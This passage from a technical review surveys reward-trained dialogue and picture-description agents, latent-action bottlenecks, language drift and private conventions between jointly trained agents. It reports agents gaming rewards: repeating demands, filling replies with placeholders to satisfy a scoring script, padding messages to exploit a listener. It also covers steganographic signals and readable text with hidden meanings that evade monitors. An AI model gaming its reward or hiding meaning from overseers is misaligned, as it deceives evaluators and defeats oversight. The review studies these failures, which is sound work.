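Reinforcement learning raised the score against the simulated partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. The agents that pursued reward often rephrased the same demand every turn. The simulated partner tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent with both methods also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that such openings rarely lead to more haggling. This frustrated people, who take "Deal" to mean that the haggling is over.

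Freezing the partner therefore kept the messages understandable, but it gave the learning agent a fixed target whose weaknesses it could exploit.

### One decision per reply

An agent that writes word by word makes a separate decision for each word. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, start from the usual policy gradient for such an agent:

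∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σⱼ Rₜⱼ · ∇ log p(wₜⱼ | earlier words of the reply, cₜ) ].

J is the expected total reward and θ is the network's weights. The index t counts the agent's replies and j counts the words in a reply. The chosen word is wₜⱼ, the conversation so far is cₜ, and Rₜⱼ is the reward that follows, measured against an average. Each term makes a word more probable if an above-average reward followed it. A good final deal therefore changes the probability of every word the agent used before it, including "the" and "to", and nothing in the formula keeps the replies grammatical.

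Zhao and colleagues split each reply into two steps. An encoder reads the conversation and picks a code z, the *latent action*, with probability p(z | c). A decoder then turns the code into a sentence x with probability p(x | z). Both parts first learn from human dialogues. During reinforcement learning the decoder stays frozen, and the policy gradient adjusts only the encoder's weights, θₑ:

∇J(θₑ) = E[ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ].

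There is no longer a sum over words, so in a conversation of T replies with U words each, the number of decisions falls from T × U to T. The human negotiations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, which means one side makes about 25 decisions when choosing words but only three or four when choosing latent actions. With fewer decisions, it is easier to work out which one led to the reward.

The agent also has fewer options to choose from. Each word can be any item in the vocabulary, whereas the best latent actions consist of ten variables with 20 possible values each, so the encoder only has to set 200 probabilities per reply. This still allows 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different codes, enough for a wide range of replies. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, but most of them are gibberish.

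The frozen decoder serves the same purpose as the one between the gesture agents, but it has an advantage because the recordings come from people doing the same task. Those recordings show which sentences people write and what they use them for.

### Words and latent actions in the negotiation game

Zhao and colleagues measured language quality by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts what people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. They also counted the distinct replies each agent used across all test scenarios.

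| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Words, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent earned slightly more, but its perplexity rose by 57%, compared with 15% for the latent-action agent, even though only the word-level agent continued training on human dialogues, with one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates.

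The fall to five replies reflects the same weakness that Lewis and colleagues found. In one sample negotiation, the word-level agent repeated "I need the hat and ball" three times until the simulated user gave in, and the agent scored the full 10 points. The agent had lost most of its English, but what remained was still normal and readable, so checking individual messages would have missed the problem.

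The latent-action agent asked for different combinations, asked about its partner's preferences and insisted on particular items. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it discovered new strategies instead of exploiting a loophole. The variety of its replies supports this, but an agent could also exploit a weak partner with varied replies. The researchers did not test the agent with people, and the earlier agents' scores show that success against a simulated partner can mean little.

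Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of readability. A model that bargains harder than people do will predict human messages less well, even if its own English is flawless. Lewis and colleagues pointed this out about their agents.

Because the simulated user never learned, it and the agent could not develop a private code. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent's English degrades when it is trained with a reward. It does not test whether a decoder would keep messages between two learning agents readable.

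### Hotel bookings with a recorded user

The second test used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which one person looks for hotels, restaurants or trains and another plays the booking system. Placeholders replace names and numbers, so a reply contains a slot for the hotel's phone number instead of the actual number.

This dataset had no simulated user, so Zhao and colleagues replayed the recorded user's messages. The agent writes a reply at each system turn, but the next user message comes from the recording, whatever the agent wrote. A script then checks whether the replies together contain everything the user asked for. The *success rate* is the share of dialogues that pass, and it also serves as the reward. BLEU here compares the agent's replies with the recorded human ones.

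| Agent | Perplexity | BLEU | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
| Words, after | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Latent actions, before | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
| Latent actions, after | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

Both agents came close to the human success rate of 82.3%. The word-level agent did so by writing strings of placeholders. Its reply to one train request had placeholders for a train number, a day, the same day again and two more train numbers. The scoring script counts the placeholders and ignores the sentences around them. For the same request, the latent-action agent wrote normal sentences that gave the departure and arrival times and offered to book a ticket. When Zhao and colleagues added one supervised update for every 100 reinforcement learning updates, the word-level agent's sentences became readable again, but it received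 less reward.

This is strong evidence that the latent-action design as a whole preserves language better at the same level of success, but it doesn't show which part of the design is responsible. The frozen decoder, the shorter sequence of decisions and the smaller set of choices were introduced together, and no experiment separated them. The frozen decoder seems the most likely reason, since the reward can no longer change how a given code becomes a sentence. But BLEU still fell by a third, so choosing different codes is enough to make the language somewhat worse.

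### Why discrete codes beat Gaussian ones

Zhao and colleagues also tried codes made of 200 continuous numbers drawn from a Gaussian, as in an ordinary VAE. In the negotiation game, this version earned a higher reward than the discrete one before reinforcement learning (4.48 compared with about 2.7) but a lower one after it (6.67 compared with 7.27). Training with Gaussian codes was unstable and often broke down.

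They suspect that exploration is the cause. Suppose the policy draws one code number from a Gaussian centred at 0 with a spread of 1. If it draws 2 and the negotiation goes well, the update moves the centre toward 2. Later draws will include values near 4, and another lucky result can move the centre again. The policy can eventually reach codes that were absent from the decoder's training, where the decoder's output is unpredictable. With a discrete variable, reinforcement learning can only shift probability among its 20 values.

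Discrete codes reduce this problem but don't remove it. Training on several thousand dialogues can cover only a tiny fraction of 10 trillion combinations, so the policy can still choose one that the decoder has never received. But the decoder will usually have received each part of that combination in training, which is not true of a continuous number far outside the usual range.

The supervised stage has a related weakness. In a standard VAE for dialogue, one encoder sees the human reply and picks a code for the decoder to rebuild it from. A second encoder, which sees only the conversation, learns to imitate the first and takes over when the agent has to write its own replies. The decoder then receives codes from an encoder it did not train with. In the negotiation game, this gave a perplexity of 80 with discrete codes and about 110,000 with Gaussian ones. Zhao and colleagues got 5.35 with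 both types of code by using only the encoder that sees the conversation. Their version maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL( p(z | c) ‖ p(z) ),

where p(z) is a uniform distribution for discrete codes and the standard Gaussian for continuous ones.

Reducing the weight β from 0.01 to 0 lowered the best reward from 7.27 to 4.23 for discrete codes and from 6.67 to 4.83 for Gaussian ones. Without the penalty, the encoder learned to choose almost the same code every time for a given conversation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what an agent tries, and the agent tried few alternatives. A small penalty was enough to prevent this. A discrete variable that always takes the same value incurs a penalty of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so ten incur about 30, which a weight of 0.01 reduces to 0.3.

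This penalty (β) applies only before reinforcement learning, whereas the fluency term in the translation experiments acted during it. The penalty's main benefit is to leave the agent with enough variety to explore.

### Codes that describe the reply

The encoder sees only the conversation, so its codes might describe what the user has said instead of what the agent is about to do. To address this, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) first trained a VAE to compress and rebuild the replies in *LAVA*. In their best version, the dialogue encoder then learns to choose codes close to those the VAE assigns to the human reply. The VAE's distribution replaces the uniform one in the penalty above.

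To compare the code spaces, they moved in steps from the code for a hotel recommendation to the code for a taxi booking and decoded the points in between. With LAVA, most of the intermediate replies were also about recommending or booking something. The earlier method produced unrelated replies along the way, such as a restaurant's address and phone number.

LAVA's success rate on MultiWOZ was 83.4%, compared with 78.2% for Lubis and colleagues' reproduction of the earlier discrete agent, and the two had the same BLEU score. Gaussian codes again did worse, at 66.5% with the earlier method and 70.4% with the best version of LAVA. LAVA's success rate was 94.8% under a revised scoring script that no longer penalised agents for omitting a train number nobody had requested.

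That is well above the 82.3% for the human dialogues. It would be strange if a small network served customers better than the people it learned from, so the figure reflects the script at least as much as the agent. Lubis and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded user does not react to the agent and that only a test with people could settle the question.

### How a frozen decoder can still produce nonsense

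*Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*, by Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022), shows that Gaussian codes can succeed with better training. Three changes made reinforcement learning more stable:

- The reward includes a penalty for codes that stray from the standard Gaussian, so the agent maximises success − β × KL.
- Each update mixes new replies with stored ones that succeeded earlier.
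- Each update draws on several dialogues instead of one, which makes the gradient less noisy.

With continuous Gaussian codes, the agent reached a success rate of 95.9% and a BLEU of 10.3. When Vlastelica and colleagues used discrete codes with their method, success was 92.1% and BLEU 14.3. Discrete codes therefore have no general advantage in success once training constrains the continuous ones. The comparison suggests a trade-off between completing tasks and staying close to what people wrote.

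They also found that an agent could have a very high success rate and a BLEU score of almost zero, even though the decoder was frozen throughout. In one example, a user asked for a booking reference, and the agent replied with dozens of placeholders for the hotel's name, reference number and phone number. Without the extra restraints, the policy chose codes that were outliers under the Gaussian, much as Zhao and colleagues had suspected.

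As with the gesture decoder, freezing the weights is not enough without also limiting the codes, because a decoder that writes one word at a time can produce a lot of nonsense when it receives an unfamiliar code.

### What happened when people used the agents

*Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) tested four dialogue systems with online workers acting as users. Each worker received a goal, talked to one system and reported whether the system had met the goal. The researchers collected 400 dialogues per system.

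| System | Success rate with the recorded user | Success rate with people | Rating by people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT (writes words) | 67.2% | 90.8% | 4.34 |
| LAVA (discrete latent actions) | 94.8% | 63.3% | 3.44 |
| LAVA+PLAS (continuous latent actions) | 73.4% | 63.0% | 3.34 |
| HDSA (predicted dialogue actions) | 74.5% | 55.3% | 3.09 |

LAVA's success rate fell by more than 31 points when it talked to people. The system with the lowest score on the recorded dialogues did best with people. Across the four systems, success on the recorded dialogues correlated negatively (−0.46) with success as people judged it, though four systems are too few to put much weight on the exact number.

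These results do not show that choosing words works better than choosing latent actions. AuGPT builds on GPT-2, a large pretrained language model, and learned from far more text than the small networks in LAVA. LAVA's performance also dropped in live conversations partly because it relied on a tracking program to summarize what the user wanted, and that program got the whole summary right only about 52% of the time. With the recorded dialogues, LAVA received a correct summary.

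LAVA+PLAS, a variant of LAVA, keeps each number in its continuous code within a fixed range and pulls it toward the codes of recorded replies. Its reward comes from a network trained on the recorded dialogues to predict success. The variant scored 21 points lower than LAVA with the recorded user but about the same with people. LAVA scored higher with the recorded user because it was trained on the same score used to evaluate it.

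Tests with a separate simulated user, which did react to the systems' replies, came closer to the human results. AuGPT again had by far the highest success rate and HDSA the lowest. LAVA+PLAS was somewhat ahead of LAVA (45.3% compared with 40.0%), whereas the two were nearly level in the tests with people. None of the four systems had trained against this simulated user. In the negotiation game, by contrast, the agents trained and were scored against the same kind of partner, and their gains did not carry over to people. A simulated user seems to predict human results much better when the agent has not trained against it and so could not learn its weaknesses.

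### Latent actions in large language models

Large language models already write fluent text, so recent work uses latent actions mainly to make reinforcement learning more efficient. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoLA, which learns a compact set of actions for steering a language model. Jia and colleagues report that reinforcement learning over these actions improved performance on agent tasks and preserved the model's existing abilities, whereas ordinary word-level training damaged them. CoLA also halved the computing time on tasks where the model had to think at length.

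Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, extended the idea to models that discuss images. Their method works as follows:

1. One network looks at a piece of text together with the token that comes next (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns that step one of 128 actions.
2. A second network, the *language world model*, learns to predict the next token from the earlier text and the action.
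3. A policy learns to guess the action from the earlier text alone, since the next token does not exist yet when the model is writing.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the policy, while the language world model stays frozen.

At each step the policy chooses among 128 actions instead of about 152,000 tokens, but it still makes one choice per token. Its actions can therefore carry much more information than the latent variables in the earlier dialogue agents. Those agents used ten variables with 20 values each, which carry at most about 43 bits per reply. A choice among 128 actions carries up to 7 bits, so the choices in a typical reply of 200 tokens can carry up to about 1,400 bits. The frozen model still has to turn the actions into text.

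Li and colleagues tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on role-play and personalised conversation. Latent actions improved scores by 4% on average over ordinary token-level training and made the replies more varied, but training took 8% longer. Another language model did the scoring, so the results show that an automatic judge rates the method at least as highly as ordinary training. Fluency was high with both methods, so it is hard to tell whether the bottleneck helps preserve it.

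Li and colleagues say it is unclear which concepts the 128 latent actions capture or how they relate to behaviour people would recognise. This matters less to a user, who reads only the decoded text, than to someone who wants to understand why the policy produced it. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, a 2026 paper on language models that reason in discrete codes, adds a separate decoder that translates those codes into readable steps. The model does not depend on this translation, so a reader has to trust that the decoder translated the codes correctly.

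## Describing pictures to human listeners

The latent-action dialogue agents had partners that did not learn. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) instead trained speakers together with a listener that was also learning. They then had people take the listener's place and collected 400 human judgements for each speaker.

Both players see the same two pictures, a target and a distractor, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a message and the listener picks one of the two, so a blind guess is right half the time. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 otherwise. The pictures come from a collection of 10,000 clip-art scenes about two children, Mike and Jenny, and people have written several captions for each scene. The results below are for the difficult version of the game,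 in which the two pictures look alike.

Lazaridou and colleagues first had people play both roles using only the existing captions. When the speaker picked one of the target's captions at random, without seeing the distractor, the listener chose correctly 81% of the time. When the speaker could see the distractor and choose a caption with it in mind, the listener was correct 97% of the time. Ordinary captions are therefore good enough for this game, as long as the speaker avoids those that also fit the distractor.

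### Better with the partner, worse with people

The speakers differed in what they learned from:

- The speaker that started *from scratch* sent messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100, none of which meant anything at first. It learned only from the reward.
- The *plain captioner* imitated human captions of the target and received no reward.
- The *reward-tuned* speaker started as a captioner and then trained on the listener's reward. One version also had a KL penalty for straying from the original captioner.
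- The *noisy-channel* speaker kept the captioner frozen. The captioner proposed 20 captions, and the speaker learned only which one to send.

| Speaker | Success with the partner agent | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Reward tuning, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Reward tuning, with penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Plain captioning | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel (choice among 20 samples) | 0.83 | 0.86 |

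The speaker that started from scratch did best with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant, as with other codes that agents have invented without human data. Reward tuning is more worrying because it began with usable English. People understood the plain captioner 78% of the time. Tuning raised the partner's success by five points, so a designer who looked only at that score would have thought the training had worked, but it lowered people's success by sixteen points. Even with the penalty, people's success fell by nine points.

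The comparison between reward tuning and the noisy channel is not entirely fair. The reward-tuned speaker never sees the distractor, so it can learn only which details tend to help, while the noisy-channel speaker sees both pictures and can choose a caption for that pair. Some of the noisy-channel speaker's lead must come from this extra information and not from the frozen captioner.

### Three kinds of drift

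Lazaridou and colleagues divide drift into three kinds and propose ways to measure each.

*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency and grammar. Without the penalty, the reward-tuned speaker described one picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model trained on English captions can detect this because it assigns such messages a very low probability.

*Semantic drift* is a loss of literal meaning. One speaker sent "the tent is in the tree" and seemed to be using "tree" to mean the ground. The sentence is grammatical, so the text-only model penalizes it little. The researchers measured semantic drift using the probability that a captioning model, conditioned on the target picture, assigns to the message. They also counted how many of the message's words appear in human captions of the target.

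*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between how the partner agent and a person interpret the same message. It is the hardest kind of drift to measure, because measuring it automatically would require predicting how a person would interpret the message. As a rough substitute, Lazaridou and colleagues subtract human success from the partner's success.

| Speaker | Log probability from text alone | Log probability given the picture | Partner's success minus human success |
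|---|---|---|---|
| Plain captioning | −8.6 | −7.7 | −0.01 |
| Reward tuning, no penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | +0.20 |
| Reward tuning, with penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | +0.10 |
| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | −0.03 |

The measures overlap a good deal. A garbled message is improbable whatever the picture shows, so structural drift also lowers the score used to measure semantic drift. The last column mixes causes too, because people misunderstood the unpenalised speaker at least partly because it produced gibberish. That makes the column weak evidence of whether the agents had a private interpretation of normal sentences.

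### Choosing among twenty captions

In the noisy-channel method, the frozen captioner looks only at the target and draws 20 captions. The speaker then gives each caption s a score:

score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener who reads the caption s will pick the target. Only this estimate is trained on the reward. The second factor is the captioner's probability for s, which is higher for normal descriptions.

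Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is holding a ball" a probability of 0.4. Mike has a hat in both pictures, so the listener would have to guess, and the speaker estimates the chance of success at 0.5. Jenny holds a ball only in the target, so the speaker's estimate for that caption is 0.95. Multiplying the two probabilities for each caption gives scores of 0.30 for Mike and 0.38 for Jenny. The speaker therefore sends the sentence about Jenny, even though the captioner gives the one about Mike a higher probability.

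This resembles a latent bottleneck because the policy can send only captions produced by a frozen generator, which was trained on text people wrote. The number of the chosen caption serves as the code. With 20 captions to choose from, it carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

The method has two advantages over the gesture decoder. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the captioner, so the policy can't produce unfamiliar codes. The captioner also describes the target picture, so most candidates are true of it, whereas the gestures weren't tied to any meaning.

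The drawback is that the speaker is limited to whichever captions are sampled. If none of the 20 captions mentions Jenny's ball, the speaker can't mention it either. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly with a general language model, since many of its samples would have little to do with the situation.

Freezing the captioner did not by itself keep the messages clear to people. A second speaker, the *product of experts*, also chose among 20 samples, but it merged the two pictures into a single list of numbers before comparing them with each caption. Its less restricted version succeeded 92% of the time with its partner, nine points above the noisy channel, but 81% of the time with people, five points below it.

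This speaker also produced the caption that placed the tent in the tree. A captioner makes mistakes, and a speaker can learn to select captions that contain them if its partner responds well. The noisy channel is probably safer because it compares each caption with each picture separately, much as a listener would. This makes arbitrary links between captions and pairs of pictures less likely.

### True sentences with private meanings

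Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds. They removed the captioner and had the product-of-experts speaker choose among human captions of the target, so every message it could send was fluent and true.

Each agent has a vision network that turns a picture into numbers. These networks stayed frozen in the earlier experiments, but in the next ones, training adjusted more and more of the two agents.

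| What training adjusted | Success with the partner agent | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The choice of caption and the speaker's vision network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The choice of caption and both vision networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

People began four points ahead of the partner and ended eight points behind, although they read nothing but correct English throughout.

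In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but its partner chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken the sentence to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target picture has less intense pixels. They did not establish which detail the agents used.

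Such a meaning can arise by accident, like the codes in Barrett's urns. Suppose the speaker happens to mention hats slightly more often when the target is the darker picture. The listener then gains by picking the darker picture whenever it reads about a hat. This makes the hat caption more rewarding for dark targets, so the speaker uses it more often for them and comes to use a caption about a tree for light ones, though both captions remain true and grammatical.

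The listener now gets its information from which caption the speaker chooses, and the caption's literal content no longer matters. The game requires only one bit, to identify the target from two pictures. A choice among five true captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, which is more than enough for a private code. Trainable vision networks make such a code easier to develop because the agents can learn to respond to details, such as average brightness, that a person would ignore.

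Checking the messages one by one would not expose the code. "Mike has a hat" is good English and fits the picture, so it would satisfy both the fluency term and the image term from the translation experiments. The mismatch appears only when someone else replaces the listener.

The experiment's weakness is that the human figure fell only slightly, from 92% to 88%. If each figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, a drop of that size is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. The partner's rise is much clearer, but it could partly reflect vision networks that had adapted to clip art. That adaptation would not explain why people did worse, so the case for private meanings depends on the small human decline and individual examples such as the hat.

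People also form private conventions, as when two friends settle on a nickname for something, but both friends are there when the convention forms. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) simulates this with repeated picture games in which the speaker and listener can both see every earlier round. In contrast, the human listeners who read "Mike has a hat" had no record of the training in which the agents formed their convention.

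Networks that produce pictures can hide information too. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied two jointly trained networks, one that turned aerial photographs into maps and another that turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded both accurate reconstructions and maps that looked real. The second network restored details that the maps did not visibly contain, such as black dots on a roof that the map showed as plain grey. The first network had stored them in faint, fine-grained variations in the map. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression. As training went on, the second network also became sensitive to weaker signals, which made hiding them easier. Adding noise is therefore a simple defence against signals too fine for people to notice, but it would not remove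 the private meaning of "Mike has a hat", because that depends on which sentence the speaker chooses.

### A listener that does not learn

A private meaning like this can develop only if the listener adapts, so Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that distinguish the target from the distractor, then froze it. If this listener associates "hat" with hats and not with dark pictures, the speaker gains nothing by mentioning a hat whenever the target is dark.

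The next table compares speakers that trained with a learning listener to speakers that trained with this frozen one. The "imitation plus reward" speaker learned from human captions and the listener's reward at the same time.

| Speaker | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the frozen listener | The frozen listener, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
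| Reward tuning, with penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Imitation plus reward | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Freezing the listener raised two speakers' scores by five or six points, made almost no difference to the noisy-channel speaker, and may have hurt the fourth slightly. The samples are too small for any of these changes to be conclusive. The results fit the private-meanings explanation but don't prove it.

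They also show that a speaker can exploit a frozen listener. This listener predicted human success well before any speaker had trained against it, and came within two points for three of these four speakers. After that training, it overrated three of them by 6 to 12 points. The simulated users in the dialogue experiments had the same weakness. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) likewise describes a fixed listener as largely preventing semantic drift, except where the speaker learns to exploit oddities in the listener's behaviour.

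A listener trained on broader data should have fewer oddities for a speaker to exploit. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, as a frozen listener, and rewarded a captioner according to how confidently CLIP could pick out the right picture from 100. People who then used the captions to find a picture among ten similar ones succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captions and 47.6% with the tuned ones.

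The tuned captions beat the human ones, at 42.8%, but the human captions were a weak standard because they came from descriptions attached to images on the web, such as "digital art selected for the #". For the same image, the tuned captioner mentioned a boy in a pond and a lot of stars. Training on a reward can therefore make messages more useful to people when the listener already has a wide knowledge of human language and stays fixed during training.

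### Modern vision-language models and an exploited listener

The closest recent counterpart also uses a fixed listener. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to describe an object in a photograph to a listener, who had to point to the object. In the human test, people heard each description and clicked on the object they thought it meant.

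In some versions, the listener was a frozen Molmo model. In others, it was a version of Molmo that Wright and Suhr had trained on recordings of people's eye movements and then frozen. This gaze listener predicts where a person would look after each word. Some speakers earned a reward if the listener found the object, while others earned it word by word as the listener's attention moved closer to the object.

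| Speaker | People found the object | Average number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo without further training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Molmo listener, reward for the final choice | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Molmo listener, word-by-word reward | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reached the object | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Gaze listener, word-by-word reward | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

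The best trained speaker raised human success by almost 11 points, which again shows that a frozen listener can provide a useful reward. But its descriptions were more than five times as long as the human ones, and people still did better with the human descriptions.

Some speakers learned to exploit the listener. The speaker trained with the Molmo listener and the word-by-word reward put double spaces in 53% of its messages. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object without adding any meaning. The spaces sometimes fell inside words, which disrupted the speech synthesiser that read the descriptions to people. The speaker trained with the gaze listener and the same kind of reward never did this.

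Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates. Molmo can use these because its training included pointing at images, but they are useless to a person looking at an ordinary photograph. In one version without the KL penalty, the messages shrank to one or two tokens even as the reward rose.

A simpler method did nearly as well. After training on about 88 human-written descriptions without the listener's reward, Molmo succeeded 60.3% of the time with a different model as the judge. The best speaker in the table reached 61.9% with that judge but used about six times as many words. The benefits of the listener's reward also did not transfer cleanly to two other vision-language models.

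The listener stayed fixed in all these versions, so the experiment does not test whether modern models develop private meanings together. Evidence on that comes only from text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two language models as a pair. One describes in English the numbers that represent a third language model's internal state, and the other rebuilds those numbers from the description. The reward measures only how accurate the rebuilt numbers are, so it does not require readable English.

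The descriptions stayed readable because both models first learned from ordinary English summaries and a KL penalty discouraged later changes. In some early runs without that first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to a hidden code, though they have not observed one in the full system.

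Readable text could still have a private meaning, as the hat example shows. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) uses a version of the relabelling argument to prove that the reconstruction score cannot detect this. To look for private conventions, Denamganaï swapped the trained readers between two pairs. Each reader used a description to pick a true statement about a conversation from false variants that differed in one or two claims.

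For the pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reader did as well as the original partner. For the pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original partner did better by 12 percentage points, measured as a share of the possible improvement over a reader with the wrong description. That advantage reversed when the true statement was reworded, so whatever convention the Gemma pair shared seems to have depended on exact wording. Both readers did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, so private conventions were not the main obstacle. All the readers were networks, and a person may miss things that an outside network can pick up.

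## Adaptive menus, command signals and robot arms tried on people

No one tested the touch-screen system on people, but researchers did test other learned interfaces: menus that rearrange themselves, joysticks that steer a robot arm through a learned code, and controls that learn during use. The systems differ in who has to adapt. The menus learn from a simulated user and stop learning once a person takes over. The robot arm's decoder learns from demonstrations, and the person then has to learn what the joystick does. With the controls that learn during use, the person and the interface adapt to each other within the same half hour.

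### A menu that learns from a simulated user

*MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022) trained a user agent and an interface agent together on a small task in virtual reality. The user changes a game character until it matches a target. The character has five attributes, such as shoes and shirt, with three options each, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible characters. A toolbar shows three items at a time and has a "Next" button. In the static version, each page holds the three options for one attribute. In the adaptive version, the interface agent chooses which three of the 15 items to show.

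The user agent has two levels. The upper level learns which slot of the toolbar to aim for. It observes the pointer's position, the items on display, the current character and the target. Its reward is

−α × (share of attributes that are still wrong) − (1 − α) × (decision time + movement time) + 1 on success,

where α sets the balance between accuracy and speed.

The lower level moves the pointer using formulas from research on human pointing, and does not learn. The pointer lands at a random spot around the centre of the slot, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the slot's width. Langerak and colleagues give the resulting hit rate as 96%, though a normal distribution with that spread would put over 99% of landings inside the slot. Movements take longer when the target is far away or requires more precision, as *Fitts's law* describes. Another formula gives the time a person needs to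 search a menu and decide.

The user agent therefore learns its own strategy, but its speed and errors are modelled on a person's. Langerak and colleagues stress that the method needs no user data. It needs none for this menu, but the formulas summarise earlier measurements of people, so the training still depends indirectly on human data.

### Why labelled items leave little room for a private code

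The interface agent receives the same reward as the user agent but does not observe the target, so it has to infer what the user wants from the current character and the recent clicks. The touch-screen interface also had to infer the user's wishes, but it determined what each gesture did as well. Here the application determines what each click does. A click on the red shirt produces a red shirt, whatever the agents have learned, and the interface agent controls only which items appear next.

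This blocks the relabelling argument. If the user agent clicked on blue shoes to mean a red shirt, the character would get blue shoes and both agents would lose reward.

The agents could still use the order of the clicks as a small code. If all five attributes need changing, the user agent could fix them in up to 5! = 120 orders, which carry at most 6.9 bits. The pair might settle on a rule that changing the shoes first means the shirt should be red. But much of this information would arrive too late to be useful, since each click also completes part of the task. The labels would still be correct, but a person who didn't know the rule would get worse suggestions and have to press "Next" more often.

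Another demonstration in the same paper gives the agents more freedom. The user agent has to grab an object beyond its reach, and the interface agent can bring objects closer. The user agent learned to signal its choice by moving toward the object it wanted, as a person probably would. The agents could also have agreed that a movement to the left meant the object on the right. They may have settled on moving toward the object because it leaves less distance to cover afterwards. Langerak and colleagues tried this version only in simulation.

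### Fewer clicks but no time saved

Twelve people tested the character menu with a headset and controller. They completed 30 trials with each of four interfaces, and the researchers discarded the first six as practice. Two interfaces used standard classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and a Bayes classifier. Both had learned from more than 3,000 interactions by six other people and filled the toolbar with the three items they rated most likely to come next.

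| Interface | Actions per task | Seconds per task | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static menu | 6.19 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| Trained with the user agent | 4.23 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| SVM trained on people's clicks | 4.40 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Bayes classifier trained on people's clicks | 4.12 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

People needed almost a third fewer actions with the interface trained with the user agent than with the static menu, a statistically significant difference. They didn't finish sooner, however, because each action took about 50% longer. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people had learned where to find things in the static menu, whereas the adaptive one kept changing. Neither the user agent's formulas nor the reward included this familiarity. A more realistic user agent might have led to an interface that moved items less often.

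The three adaptive menus did not differ significantly, but with 12 participants this is only weak evidence that they are equally good. The Bayes classifier had the best average on both measures. It used data from just six people, so for this menu the simulated user saved a fairly small amount of data collection and required about 36 hours of training. A simulated user would be more useful for new kinds of interface, where no recordings exist, or for designs that change often.

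The results show that an interface can learn from a simulated partner and still work with people. If the two agents had relied heavily on a private order of clicks, the interface would probably have done worse than the classifiers, which had learned from real users.

### Steering a robot arm with two numbers

Some people with disabilities use a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair to eat or pour a drink. The arm may have seven joints, but a joystick has only two axes, so users usually switch between modes. The joystick moves the hand sideways in one mode and turns it in another. Cutting a piece of tofu and picking it up can take half a dozen switches.

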